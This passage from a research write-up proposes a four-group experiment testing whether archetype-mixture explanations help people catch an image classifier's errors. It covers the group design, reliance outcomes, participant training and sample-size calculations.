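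A mixture is also harder to interpret than a similar image, because the reader has to work out what each archetype stands for, combine the archetypes in the right proportions and decide whether the result supports the label. HIVE gives some idea of the effort involved, since people needed an average of 13.6 minutes for a ProtoPNet study and 6.9 minutes for a Grad-CAM study, even though Kim and colleagues had removed most of ProtoPNet's technical details. Weights that look exact might also increase trust without increasing understanding.

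Archetypes could be easier in one respect, because a person who uses the classifier daily can learn the shared set once. A short experiment in which people see every archetype for the first time would not measure this advantage.

### A study of archetype mixtures

A direct test would give the same images and predictions to four randomly assigned groups:

1. The first group sees the predicted class and the classifier's confidence.
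2. The second group also sees the six nearest training images.
3. The third group instead sees the three archetypes with the largest weights, with two exemplars for each, the weights and a note on whether the residual is unusually long.
4. The fourth group sees the same display as the third, but with the mixture of a different image that has the same predicted class.

The second, third and fourth groups all see six example photographs, so the number of pictures cannot explain a difference between them. Comparing the third and fourth groups tests whether the content of the mixture matters. If the fourth group does as well as the third, people are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to the information it contains about the image.

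The first group needs to see the model's confidence because it is a strong alternative to example images. In the visual tasks of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the prediction brought most of the gain in accuracy. Of the additional aids, the model's probabilities gave the highest accuracy, but the differences between the aids were not significant.

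Each participant judges 40 test images, half of them misclassified. For each image, the participant first chooses between the predicted class and one competitor, one of which is always correct, without knowing which is the prediction. The participant then sees the prediction with the group's display and gives a final answer. Choosing the competitor counts as rejecting the prediction. The pairs of classes should be ones that people in a pilot study tell apart correctly about 70% of the time without help, so that participants know enough to use the evidence but not so much that they can ignore it.

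Recording the first answer makes it possible to see how the advice changed people's minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the first answer and the model's advice differ:

| | Participant keeps the first answer | Participant switches to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| The model is right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the model |

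If a participant's first answer already agrees with the model's advice, the researchers can't tell whether the participant relied on the model. These cases still count towards the main score, which is the share of wrong predictions that participants reject. A display that only makes people more suspicious would also raise this score, so the researchers should report it with d′ and the share of right predictions that participants reject. They should also calculate the results for the classifier's actual error rate, as for the bird photographs above.

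Participants need practice with the archetypes before the test. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses three training sessions, with 5, 10 and 15 explained images. After each session, participants predict the model's label for seven new images without explanations. The archetype study could use the same sessions, which would also measure how well people predict the classifier's labels. Comparing the first and second halves of the main test would show whether people keep improving as they get to know the archetypes.

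The study would have to be larger than most of its predecessors. In HIVE's bird studies, the share of errors that people caught had a standard deviation across participants of 24 to 36 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the study would need about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups. With 50 per group, it would reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

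Comparing the third group with the first would show whether archetype mixtures help at all, and comparing it with the second would show whether they help enough more than similar images to justify the extra effort. The researchers should analyse images with long residuals separately. If the third group misses errors mainly on those images, the archetypes describe them badly and better exemplars would not help. If it misses just as many errors on images with short residuals, the problem is more likely to be how people read the mixture.
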